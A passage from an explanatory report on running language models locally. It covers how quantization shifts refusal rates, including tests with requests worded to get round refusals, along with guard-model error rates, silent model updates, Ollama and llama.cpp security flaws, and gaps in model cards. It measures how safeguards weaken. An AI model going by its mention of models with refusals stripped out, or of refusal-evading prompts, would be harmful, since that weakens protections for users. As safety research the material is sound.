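|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

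Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, a similar 4-bit method. The other two used 2-bit and 3-bit formats from llama.cpp. None used Q4_K_M, llama.cpp's common 4-bit format. No Q4_K_M build changed its refusal rate by more than three points, as counted by an AI judge, but one of the six still failed Kadadekar's full set of safety checks.

The size of the losses depends on how one counts refusals. By the AI judge's count, the largest change was 57 points, not 68, and no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points, so the one in the table would not have reached the study's ten-point threshold. The quality measure is also narrow, because it compares an answer's wording with a reference text, which doesn't establish that the answer is correct.

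Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters and found changes in both directions. Kaya chose the main tests before collecting the data for them, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards.

The clearest change was in Llama 3.2 3B, which complied with fewer harmful requests at 4 bits than at 16. On 400 requests worded to get round refusals, its compliance rate fell from 45.0% to 34.8%. It stopped complying with 54 requests and started complying with 13.

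This didn't make the 4-bit build better at recognizing harm. Its refusal rate was also 5.7 points higher on harmless requests written in the same style, although that comparison was exploratory. It hardly changed on plainly worded safe requests.

Qwen2.5 3B moved the other way, with harmful replies rising from 18.0% to 24.2% in a stress test designed to make refusing difficult. The third model, Qwen3 4B, did not change significantly. Kaya then tried Q4_K_M on the two models that had shifted. Neither model's overall rate changed significantly, but the judge's verdict still changed on 12% to 16% of individual requests.

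To find out why the changes differed, Kaya added randomly arranged errors to the weights, as large as the rounding errors. On average these had almost no effect, so the direction of each change came from the particular rounding errors in that build. Even at half their size, the real errors cut Llama 3.2 3B's compliance by 5.8 points, while a general measure of how well it predicted text barely moved. A user who checked only that measure would have missed the change.

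### What the two studies support together

Both studies show that refusals can change while the text stays good, but neither supports a general rule that 4-bit builds are less safe. Their results point in opposite directions even for the same model. Kadadekar's GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 3B refused about 21 points less often than the original, whereas Kaya's complied about 5 points less often. The two studies tested different files with different requests, so the names of the model and the method are not enough to predict what a build will do.

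Q4_K_M did well in both. Across the two studies, none of eight builds shifted by more than three points overall. But eight is a small number. If a share *q* of all Q4_K_M builds had large shifts, the chance of seeing none in eight would be

$$(1-q)^8$$

This probability is still about 5% when *q* is 31%. Even if the eight builds were a random sample, which they weren't, the result would rule out only rates above roughly 30%.

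The models were also small, and AI judges did most of the scoring. Kaya, the only human rater, checked one set of results by hand and found harmful content in 38% of Qwen2.5 3B's replies, whereas the AI judge had found it in 21%.

Neither study measured caution, which is the main gap for a person who wants medical advice. A build might refuse fewer dangerous requests but recommend a doctor as often as before, or it might refuse as many and recommend a doctor less often.

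Kaya advises people to use 8-bit builds if they have enough memory, and to compare each 4-bit build with its original. The comparison is unrealistic for most home users because it requires hundreds of harmful test requests and a way to score the replies. Someone running OpenAI's own file of gpt-oss-20b has less to worry about, because OpenAI trained the model's refusals at the precision it released. This doesn't apply to builds that other people have compressed further.

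People who don't write in English should be more careful. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, tested harmful requests in three languages. The table gives the percentage of replies that were safe.

| Model | Precision | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 bits | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
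| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 bits (AWQ) | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16 bits | 87.1 | 81.3 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 bits (AWQ) | 87.7 | 80.2 | 77.6 |

Quantization did more damage in Korean and Arabic than in English, but for Llama the language mattered far more than the precision. Some of the remaining replies were unrelated or meaningless rather than harmful, and Al Hakim and colleagues counted these separately. A Korean speaker still can't assume that a model will be as cautious in Korean as it was in English tests.

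People also share altered models with the refusals removed, including the "uncensored" versions that some members of r/LocalLLaMA prefer.

### Adding a guard model

Users can replace part of the vendor's moderation layer with a guard model, a second model that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. *TRACE* (2026) lists several that anyone can download, including Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. They range from 0.6 to 20 billion parameters.

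Their error rates vary widely. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a competing guard, reports these results from one test:

| Guard model | Safe requests flagged | Unsafe requests missed | Unsafe answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3% | 8% | 26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 7% | 14% | 39% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2% | 43% | 66% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 9% | 32% | 51% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 7% | 38% | 69% |

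All five guards missed more unsafe answers than unsafe requests. At the rates in the table, the larger Qwen3Guard would wrongly flag 30 of 1,000 harmless questions, and the smallest Llama Guard would wrongly flag 90. Everyday questions may be easier to classify than those in the test, so the real numbers could be lower. The developers of a rival product also have an interest in how these guards score.

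OpenAI's guard instead applies a policy that the user writes. It runs on the user's own equipment, and OpenAI doesn't offer it through ChatGPT or the API. In principle, someone could write a policy that flags any medical answer omitting when to seek urgent care. This would be closer to what an ordinary user needs than a filter for dangerous requests. But the guard is built on gpt-oss, so it probably shares many of the gaps in gpt-oss-20b's medical knowledge and could approve the same mistakes.

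Memory is another obstacle. On a computer with 16 gigabytes, gpt-oss-20b takes nearly 14. An 8-billion-parameter guard at 4 bits would need at least 4 more, and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard is as large as the model it would check. The smallest Qwen3Guard needs a little over 1 gigabyte at 16 bits, so it might just fit.

No published survey seems to cover whether local applications switch on a guard model by default, so it is safer to assume that an application doesn't unless its documentation says otherwise. A downloaded guard also has no effect until other software sends it each message and acts on the result. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* leaves it to developers to decide "how, if at all" to use the guard's conclusions. An application could therefore run a guard, record that an answer was unsafe and show the answer to the user anyway.

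## Is a model that never updates easier to trust?

A model that never changes is easier to learn, because what a user discovers about its mistakes stays true of that file. However, its answers about current matters get worse with time. Vendors of hosted models fix faults and add newer facts, but they can also change a model's behaviour without telling anyone. Few local users have a completely frozen system, because the software around the weights changes often.

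The evidence on learning comes from players of a labelling game and from users of hosted chatbots. No study appears to have followed self-hosting users through an update.

### Learning where a system fails

People who work with a system for long enough can learn which of its answers to check. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested what happens to that knowledge when the system improves. They hired people online to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled objects as defective or not. Players couldn't judge the objects themselves. They could accept Marvin's label, which earned 4 cents if right and cost 16 cents if wrong, or ask for the correct answer, which earned nothing.

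Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every label also earned nothing on average. Players could only make money by learning when Marvin failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. Scores rose if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced errors on new kinds of object, players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin.

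Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. A player who knows exactly which 20% of labels are wrong, and accepts only the rest, earns 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Suppose that after the update all of Marvin's errors, now 15%, fall among the objects this player trusts. Until the player notices, they earn 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents. Bansal and colleagues measure this kind of disruption with a compatibility score:

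$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

In the example, *C* is 65/80, or 0.81. The team also trained pairs of real classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans. The second classifier in each pair learned from more data and performed better, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76.

The game made it unusually easy to learn when Marvin was wrong, because its errors followed a simple rule and players found out immediately whether each label was right. A language model's errors are harder to predict, and someone who asks a model about their potassium level may never discover that the answer was wrong. Players' scores also stabilized again after the update, so the disruption was temporary.

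People can only start relearning if they know that something has changed. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that chatbot users quickly settle into a few ways of phrasing their requests. When 246 of them chose to move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became about as varied as a newcomer's. This suggests that people explore again when they know the model is new, though phrasing is only indirect evidence about trust. An unannounced update gives them no reason to explore. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting a system after an update had made it worse.

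### Unannounced changes in hosted models

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders can tell when a hosted model changes. They covered nine companies that serve their own models through an API and seven hosts that serve other companies' models. One author scored the nine companies on 29 questions, using public documents and ordinary API access, and the other audited the evidence. The questions included whether customers can pin an exact version and whether the changelog covers changes in behaviour.

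The average score was 16.4 out of 37, and the range ran from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI.

| What the company provides | Companies, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Measured safety results | 7 |
| A documented way to pin an exact version | 5 |
| A list of which version each general name refers to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 |
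| A way to confirm that the model served is the one tested | 0 |

Seven of the companies also run a chatbot, and none of them disclosed which exact version was behind it. Pinning is therefore mostly an option for programmers. A general name can also cover a lot of change. DeepSeek's API name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten successive releases in nineteen months. Customers could follow those releases in DeepSeek's notes, but not from the name alone.

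The same model name can mean different things on different platforms. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure filters the content of GPT-5 models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not apply that filter. Together AI discloses the precision at which it serves gpt-oss-120b, but Groq doesn't. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon listed it for another 143 days.

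These scores measure disclosure, not how often companies changed a model without saying so. A low score can also partly reflect limited access, since Meta kept its API behind a waiting list for part of the study.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) gives direct evidence of changes in chatbots. Vasilyev asked five chatbot configurations to rate the same 40 actions by US presidents and 15 imagined reforms twice a day for 30 days. On 27 September, Mistral moved the account to a new version of its chat service. The chatbot's average confidence in its ratings of the presidents' actions fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the ratings became milder. The main visible sign of the move was a renamed option. Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral ratings on five days in September and then returned to normal, with no visible sign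 of a change.

Such ratings have no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the changes made the chatbots better or worse. Apart from those changes, the services were fairly stable. For Gemini and the Claude models, ratings made 25 days apart usually differed less than ratings made on the same day by two companies' chatbots. What users learn about a hosted model will therefore stay true most of the time, but they may not notice when it becomes outdated.

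### What a frozen model misses

A model's weights can stay the same while the right answers change. By December 2026, gpt-oss is two and a half years out of date unless it uses a search tool. Privacy settings can make this worse. For example, the Ollama setting that turns off cloud features also turns off its web search.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right when it is new, and 5% of its right answers go out of date each year. After *t* years the number still right is

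$$70 \times 0.95^{\,t}$$

which is about 63 after two years. A user who correctly expected 70 at the start now overestimates the model by seven points, although neither the user's trust nor the model has changed. The 5% is invented, and the true rate depends on the subject. The normal range for potassium hardly moves, whereas a list of recalled medicines can change in a week.

A model that never updates also keeps its faults. DeepSeek's V3.1 model sometimes put stray characters into its output. In *Deepseek3.1 bugs*, a thread on the code editor Cursor's forum, a user complained that the Chinese character 极 kept appearing in file paths and breaking them. DeepSeek (2025) announced a corrected model, V3.1-Terminus, on 22 September and put it into its app, website and API, so people who used those services didn't have to do anything. The Cursor user knew about the fix but had to wait for Cursor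 to adopt it.

Someone running V3.1 on their own hardware had to hear about the new version, then download the whole model again from a separate page on Hugging Face. VentureBeat gives its size as 685 billion parameters, which at 8 bits each comes to about 685 gigabytes and takes about 15 hours to download on a 100-megabit connection. Anyone using a smaller quantized build had to make one from the new weights or wait for someone else to do it. DeepSeek had also changed the template for its search agent, but for ordinary chat it referred users to the template on the old model's page.

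The download also brought other changes. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, rose from 15.9 to 21.7, but its rating on competitive programming problems fell from 2,091 to 2,046 and its score on a Chinese web-browsing test fell from 49.2 to 45.0. Someone who only wanted to remove the stray characters had to accept all of these changes and relearn the model. Hosted users got the same changes without choosing them.

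It was unclear whether the new weights fully fixed the problem. The announcement promised "no more random chars", but the page for the weights promised only fewer of them. That page also mentions an error in how the file stores some weights, which DeepSeek planned to correct in a later release.

DeepSeek could replace the model in its own services, but not in the copies people had already downloaded. OpenAI has the same limitation with gpt-oss. Quantized builds that others made from the old weights also keep the fault, so someone who downloads one today gets a problem that DeepSeek removed from its own services in 2025.

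### What changes around the weights

Local users do get updates, although mostly to the software. On macOS and Windows, Ollama downloads new versions of itself automatically and installs them when the user clicks to restart. Linux users have to run the installation script again. Ollama doesn't update downloaded models automatically, but some people set up their own scripts to do so. In *Auto Update Downloaded Ollama Models*, the blogger mrleong shares one that fetches the current version of every installed model each night, so the weights under a model's name can change overnight.

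Software updates can change how a model behaves even when its weights stay the same. In February 2026, LM Studio fixed a bug that had made it misread certain model files and limit how much text those models could take in. Later that month, it fixed a template error that affected Qwen3.5 when the model worked with documents. Ollama's help pages now give a default context window of 4,096 tokens, twice the figure in its Modelfile Reference. If the default grew between versions, updating Ollama let some users' models receive more of a long document.

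Such changes are getting more frequent. In May, LM Studio introduced a design meant to let it release engine updates more often. LM Studio's *Changelog* (2026) for Bionic, a second application from the same company, lists 13 versions of its llama.cpp package in about two months of the autumn. It also lists a fix to template handling for one model family and a correction to the default settings for another.

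The weights can change too if a user refers to a model by name or address. On Ollama, for example, the short name "deepseek-r1" came to point to a different model. Docker's *Llama.cpp Gets an Upgrade* (2025) explains that llama.cpp's downloader checks whether the file at an address has changed since the last download, and the code reproduced in GitLink's *arg : allow using -hf offline (#13202)* downloads the file again if it has. Someone who starts llama.cpp with a web address could therefore get new weights without asking for them. Starting it with a file on their own disk avoids this.

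### Hashes and pinned versions

A file hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so two people whose hashes match almost certainly have the same file. A matching hash shows that an earlier test used the same weights, but not that the model is accurate or safe.

Pinning means asking for one exact version instead of whatever a name currently refers to. Hugging Face keeps a version history for its files, and its download software records a commit hash, which identifies one state of a model's page (Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download*). Docker recommends version tags and describes them as immutable, but it is promoting its own product. A tag is a label that publishers can often move to another file, so a hash is the safer record.

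Pinning the weights doesn't pin the rest of the system.

| Part | How it can change | How to hold it still |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A new download under the same name or address | Keep the file and record its hash |
| Chat template | A new model package or an application update | Save a copy of the template |
| Engine | An application update | Install or select a particular version |
| Settings | New defaults | Set the values explicitly |
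| Facts in the answers | Events in the world | Only new weights, a search tool or supplied documents help |

Ollama lets Linux users install a specific version, and Bionic lets people choose an engine and version for each model.

### Security fixes

Freezing the software that runs a model is riskier than freezing the model's weights, because old software keeps its security holes. The Hacker News' *Ollama Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw that let a stranger read an Ollama server's memory without logging in. threatroad's *Bleeding Llama*, a security newsletter, reports that this memory can include users' conversations. For someone who chose a local model to keep their blood test private, such a leak matters more than a slightly worse answer. Ollama accepts connections only from the same computer by default, so the flaw mainly threatened people who had opened their server to a network.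 Researchers counted about 300,000 servers reachable from the internet.

Ollama fixed the flaw in version 0.17.1 on 24 February 2026, but threatroad reports that the changelog didn't mention it. The security company Mondoo points out that the flaw had no public identification number until 28 April, so scanners that search for such numbers missed it for two months. Mondoo also describes flaws in Ollama's Windows updater. As of May, the developers had written but not yet released a fix for at least one of them.

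llama.cpp gives clearer notice. llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* asks people to report flaws privately and give the volunteers who maintain the project at least 90 days to repair them. In November 2026, the project released a repaired build two days before a critical flaw became public, as Faisal (2026), in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers*, reports. The flaw was in an optional component that spreads a model over several machines, so most people with a single computer were probably not exposed. ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives the exact range of affected builds, from b11450 up to but not including b12658.

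A Bionic user would have trouble using that information. LM Studio gives its llama.cpp packages its own version numbers, such as 2.83.0, and the changelog doesn't list the matching llama.cpp build. None of the changelog's entries from September to November has a security label. There may have been nothing to fix, or LM Studio may not label such fixes. Ollama's notices also put other news first. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) summarizes a November version by listing its new model, then fixes to memory use and model loading.

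### Predictability or currency

A pinned local copy gives users reason to trust that it will behave predictably. This helps someone who spends a year labeling interviews and needs the last transcript treated the same way as the first. They can test the build once, learn where it fails and keep relying on that knowledge, as long as they also pin the template, engine and settings. If they update the engine for security, they have to check that the model's answers haven't changed.

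Users have reason to trust a hosted chatbot to be up to date, which helps with a question about a medicine recalled last week. That trust depends on the vendor fixing faults without introducing worse ones, and users can verify little of this. They can pin a version through an API to make its behavior more predictable, but only until the vendor retires that version.

Local users can have some of the predictability of a fixed model and some of the improvements from new ones if they update deliberately. They can keep the old file, try the new one on the same questions and go back if it does worse. Customers of a hosted chatbot can do that only while the vendor still offers the old model.

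## What do model pages and local applications tell the user?

Model pages usually give a model's name, size and licence, but much less information about where it goes wrong. Local applications mainly help people find a file that will run on their computer. Users can miss information they need because it isn't published anywhere or is on a page they never have to open.

The evidence comes from model pages, software documentation and large-scale counts of what publishers disclose. None of it shows what self-hosting users read, or whether what they read changes how much they trust a model.

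### From search to first answer

Suppose the person with the blood test has heard good things about DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose full version has 671 billion parameters. In Ollama, they can type "ollama run deepseek-r1" and ask their question once the download finishes. This command downloads a model with 8 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen3. The command doesn't include the model's size, precision or source, and someone who copies it from a friend may never see the model's page.

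In Bionic, LM Studio's newer application, the user searches a catalogue, narrows the results by format and by what fits the device, picks a variant and downloads it, according to LM Studio's *Download Local Models*. The instructions contain nothing about accuracy. In the older LM Studio application, according to Hugging Face, the list of quantized builds highlights the one recommended for the user's hardware. That recommendation concerns what the machine can run, but a user could easily mistake it for a judgement of quality.

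LM Studio's *Download an LLM* describes the builds as "copies of the same model, provided in varying degrees of fidelity" and advises choosing 4 bits or more. Going by Kurt's tests, this is sound advice for an 8-billion-parameter model, but it is less safe for very small models, which lost much more accuracy in Khan and colleagues' tests.

It helps users to know which model wrote an answer. In October 2025, llama.cpp (2025) added an optional web interface setting that shows the model used for each message. Since September 2026, Bionic has shown model details when the user hovers over the model picker, according to LM Studio's *Bionic 1.2.1*. By November, Bionic also let users filter the model list by local or cloud.

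That filter matters to anyone who chose a local model for privacy. The Sleeping Robots blog post *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama* complains that Ollama listed cloud models without making it clear that choosing one would send the user's data elsewhere. Open WebUI can also connect to hosted models, so it raises the same issue. The information it can show about a model's weights presumably depends on the engine or vendor behind it.

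The person using a model may not be the one who installed it. Kivimäki had already set up the model for his participants, so they had no need to look at a download page.

The table describes three applications, based mainly on their makers' pages. The Ollama and LM Studio entries for known limits and warnings refer to those applications' pages for the small R1 model.

| Information | Ollama, March–May 2026 | LM Studio and Bionic, November 2025–November 2026 | llama.cpp, August 2026 |
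|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | On the model's page | On the model's page, with the source files | In the file or repository name the user supplies |
| Precision | On the page for each version | In the name of each download option | Usually in the file name |
| Chat template | On the model's page, shortened | Set from the file; shown if the file has none, or if the user asks for it | Read from the file |
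| Context length | Maximum on the model's page; length in use through a separate command | In the catalogue; the publisher can set a different length for loading | Adjusted to fit memory unless the user sets it |
| Default system prompt | None listed for R1 | Supplied with some models, such as Mistral Small 4 | Whatever the file's template contains |
| Licence | On the model's page | On the model's page | Left to the file's publisher |
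| Known limits | None listed | None listed | Left to the file's publisher |
| Warnings | None about accuracy | None about accuracy; Bionic has one about short context settings | Left to the file's publisher |

### How much text the model can take in

The context length on a model's page may be far from the one in use. In March 2026, Ollama listed a 128K context window, about 128,000 tokens, beside the short name for R1. But Ollama's *Context length* gives a default that depends on the computer's graphics memory:

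| Graphics memory | Default context length |
|---|---|
| Under 24 GiB | 4K |
| 24 to 48 GiB | 32K |
| 48 GiB or more | 256K |

Someone with an ordinary graphics card therefore gets about one thirty-second of the advertised context length unless they change the setting. R1's written reasoning also takes up part of that context, leaving less room for a long medical history.

Ollama's *FAQ* contradicts this table, giving a default context length of 4,096 tokens on all hardware. The command "ollama ps" shows the length in use, but only after the model has loaded. Ollama sets cloud models to their maximum context length by default, so a person who pastes the same long document into a cloud model and a local one may blame the local model for missing a passage it never received.

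Sometimes the problem is at least visible. *How to increase Ollama context length*, a post on The Autodidacts, describes a model for reading text from images that returned empty output at the default context length. Ollama's documented setting for changing the length had no effect, so the blogger had to find another way. Empty output prompts users to look for a fault, which they have no obvious reason to do when a model gives a fluent answer based on half a document.

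Debian Linux's December 2025 manual for llama.cpp gives a fixed default context length of 4,096 tokens. By August 2026, Debian's manual described a version that adjusts any setting the user hasn't specified to fit the available memory, but by default won't reduce the context below 4,096 tokens. Two people can therefore type the same command and get different context lengths.

In LM Studio, the details shown in the catalogue can differ from the settings the software uses. LM Studio's *Introduction to model.yaml* explains that publishers can override a model's displayed details without changing how it works, and can set its loading options in another part of the same file. In the examples for Qwen3 8B, the displayed context length is 40,960 tokens, while a separate snippet sets the loading length to 42,690. These are only examples, and the difference is small, but nothing in them links the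 two numbers.

Template errors are just as easy to miss. LM Studio normally hides the template box if the file contains a template, so users won't see a faulty one unless they look for it. Sleeping Robots reports that if Ollama doesn't recognize an imported file's own template, it ignores it. People then conclude that the new model is bad. This is a calibration error in which users have good reason for distrust but direct it at the wrong part of the system.

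### Which DeepSeek-R1?

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 together with six smaller models made by distillation. To make them, DeepSeek took existing models from Alibaba and Meta and trained them on step-by-step reasoning that R1 had generated for many problems. In May 2025, DeepSeek updated R1 and used the new version's reasoning to train Alibaba's Qwen3 8B Base. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is an Alibaba model further trained on text from DeepSeek.

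Ollama put both new models under its existing "deepseek-r1" name. Willison (2025) noted in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1-0528* that the command for the 8-billion-parameter version, which had fetched a model built on Meta's Llama a week earlier, now fetched one built on Qwen3.

Willison recommended a longer model name that spells out the version, the base model and the precision. He then found that it fetched an 8-bit build of 8.9 gigabytes, while the ordinary name fetched a 4-bit build of 5.2 gigabytes. "This is a great illustration of how confusing these names are!" he wrote. Newcomers would probably find the names at least as confusing, since Willison reviews language models regularly.

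Ollama did disclose what the short name fetched, though some parts of the page were much clearer than others.

| Part of Ollama's page | What it contained |
|---|---|
| List of versions, March 2026 | 5.2 gigabytes for the short name, 404 for the 671-billion-parameter model |
| Line above the short command | "DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B" |
| Technical details, May 2026 | Qwen3 architecture, 8.19 billion parameters, Q4_K_M |
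| Summary, May 2026 | "a family of open reasoning models with performance approaching that of leading models" |
| Licence note, May 2026 | An 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama 3.1, which was no longer in the page's list of models |

The file size alone shows that the short name can't refer to the full model. Dividing the size in bits by the number of weights gives

$$\frac{8 \times 5.2}{8.19} \approx 5.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{8 \times 5.2}{671} \approx 0.06$$

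bits per weight. The first figure is normal for a 4-bit format, which also has to store its scales. The second is impossible for a working copy of the full model. But only someone who already understands quantization would think of checking.

Ollama's summary is the most misleading part. DeepSeek compared the updated full model with OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the summary applies the comparison to the whole family, which includes a model with 1.5 billion parameters. An earlier summary, on Ollama's page for *deepseek-r1:671b-fp16*, at least mentioned that the family included six models distilled from R1 and based on Llama and Qwen, but the newer one leaves that out.

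Sleeping Robots accuses Ollama of deliberately obscuring the difference between DeepSeek-R1 and the small models distilled from it, because a famous name attracts more downloads. The post says that DeepSeek put "R1-Distill" in the small models' names and Hugging Face kept those names, but "Ollama stripped the distinction." It says people then posted on social media that they were running DeepSeek-R1 at home and wondered why it did badly. The post gives no evidence for the motive and doesn't say how many users were confused.

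According to the same post, users twice asked Ollama's maintainers to list the models separately, and the maintainers closed both requests as duplicates without changing anything. Sleeping Robots doesn't report any reason the maintainers gave for keeping the short name. In May 2026, more than a year after the first complaints, the short command still appeared under the name of the 8-billion-parameter model.

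Some of the confusion began with DeepSeek, which dropped the word "Distill" from the name of its newer small model. DeepSeek reports that this model matched a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model on a 2024 mathematics competition, so the claim that it "behaves nothing like the real model" is overstated. When Willison asked both sizes to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the full model did much better, but that is a single test. A person asking about potassium can't tell from either result how good the small model's medical advice is.

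LM Studio handled the name better. Its page for the small model gives the full name and identifies the model in the first sentence as a distilled model trained from Qwen3 8B Base (LM Studio, 2025). Yet LM Studio's *deepseek-r1*, the page for the whole group, included a correctly labelled performance chart for the full-sized R1, which people couldn't get from that page. The largest model there needed up to 40 gigabytes of memory, while a 4-bit copy of the full R1 takes about 400.

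### What 500 model cards contained

Knowing a model's correct name helps only if its page describes it well. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sampled the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026.

| Disclosure | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
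| Explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Some safety-specific field | 376 | 75.2% |
| Acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Downloads did not predict how thorough a model's card was. Chae and colleagues compared each model's downloads with the number of governance-related keywords in its documentation and found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation (*R*² < 0.01). Users therefore can't assume that a popular model's risks are well documented.

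All 500 models were popular, however, so the hundredth most popular model may still be better documented than one with only a few hundred downloads.

The developer's identity was a better guide. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain more safety keywords than those for Alibaba's Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample. When the team grouped cards by how similar their text was, several groups corresponded to particular developers. Companies seem to reuse a house style across their models' cards.

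### Why counting keywords overstates disclosure

Chae and colleagues looked for safety content by searching for words from a risk framework published by NIST, the US standards agency. This makes it practical to compare 500 cards, but a matching word may carry very little information. A search for "bias" would match both a card containing the sentence "We have not tested this model for bias" and a card with detailed results from a bias test.

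Keyword searches can also produce false matches. The team found keywords about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for 256 models, but keywords about harmful bias for only 183. Depending on the exact keywords, some of the 256 may be false matches, because words like "biology" also appear in the names of ordinary science tests. It is also possible that developers write more about weapons than about bias.

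Chae and colleagues criticize statements such as "may generate harmful content", which don't identify the test, the failures or the conditions under which they occurred. A warning that a model "may make mistakes" would be similarly vague about accuracy. It is true of every language model, so it can't help users choose between models or decide which answers to check.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) classed each of 11 topics in 100 Hugging Face model cards as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation, but often superficially. Cards also frequently mentioned limitations without describing them in depth.

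The team also used three language models as judges to score the public documentation of 50 models, including closed ones. Information about hallucinations was worth up to 4 points per model, and the 50 models lost 124 of the 200 possible points, or 62%. Made-up statements are probably the main risk for someone who wants a factual answer, so this gap is more worrying for them than most of the others. The scores depend on what an automated search found, so a document that the search missed would count as missing information.

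Even a careful reader may struggle to find the information a model page contains. The 100 cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information about usage and 52 for evaluation, so a person comparing two models can't rely on finding the same information under the same heading.

### Records that software can read

Standard records could in principle solve the problem of inconsistent headings. A bill of materials for an AI model is a file that lists the model's origin, licence, data and limits in fixed fields, so that software can read and compare them. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used a free tool to generate such records for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool built each record from whatever it found on the model's page, and the publishers had not written the records themselves.

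| Field | Share of records with the field |
|---|---|
| Some description | 99.99% |
| Description with meaningful content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety risks | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. Keyword counts have the same problem to a lesser degree.

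The tool probably caused part of it. None of the 97,940 records had an entry for intended use, while Mamirov and colleagues found that roughly 60% of their 100 cards mentioned uses to avoid. Usage information was spread over 97 headings, so a tool that searches for a fixed field could easily miss it. The zero therefore shows that the tool failed to extract the information, not that publishers never provided it. The 0.22% may be too low for the same reason.

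The tool also scores each record out of 100. It multiplies the share of fields present in each category by the category's weight *W*, adds the results and applies a penalty factor *P* for missing important fields:

$$\text{score} = P \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{\text{fields present}_i}{\text{total fields}_i}\, W_i$$

The average score was 54.3, which Erfan and colleagues call moderately complete. That label is too favorable, because a page with almost no useful documentation scores only about eight points lower. The lowest score in the study was 46.6, which is what a record would get with the lowest observed mark in every category (20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1) and a 5% penalty. Most of those points come from basics such as the model's name and type.

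Links to a research paper and a dataset were a better sign than the overall score that a model's page would cover technical limitations. About 49% of models with both links had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 7% of models with neither. This is only an association, and gaps in what the tool detects affect these figures too, but a user can check for both links in a few seconds.

Many of the 269 top-scoring models were in GGUF, the format that local users often download. This is encouraging, but someone who makes a quantized build may copy the original model's card, including test scores that came from the original model rather than the quantized build.

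### Tracing a model to its source

Many local models are modified versions of other models, so users need to know where a build came from. For *Visible but Not Yet Curatable*, Lu, Qian and Jin (2026) searched Hugging Face for small and derived models in May 2026 and collected records of 191,375 repositories. They also gathered 2,214 research papers about such models and asked whether the public records were good enough for a library to identify and preserve the models.

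About 90.7% of the papers offered at least one useful piece of evidence. Only 18.1% had both usable evidence about the source model and evidence of released files, and 6.1% met the strictest standard. Just 5.6% linked directly to a Hugging Face repository. These percentages describe papers, so they don't measure how many repositories are poorly documented. The searches also targeted particular kinds of model, so the results may not hold for Hugging Face as a whole.

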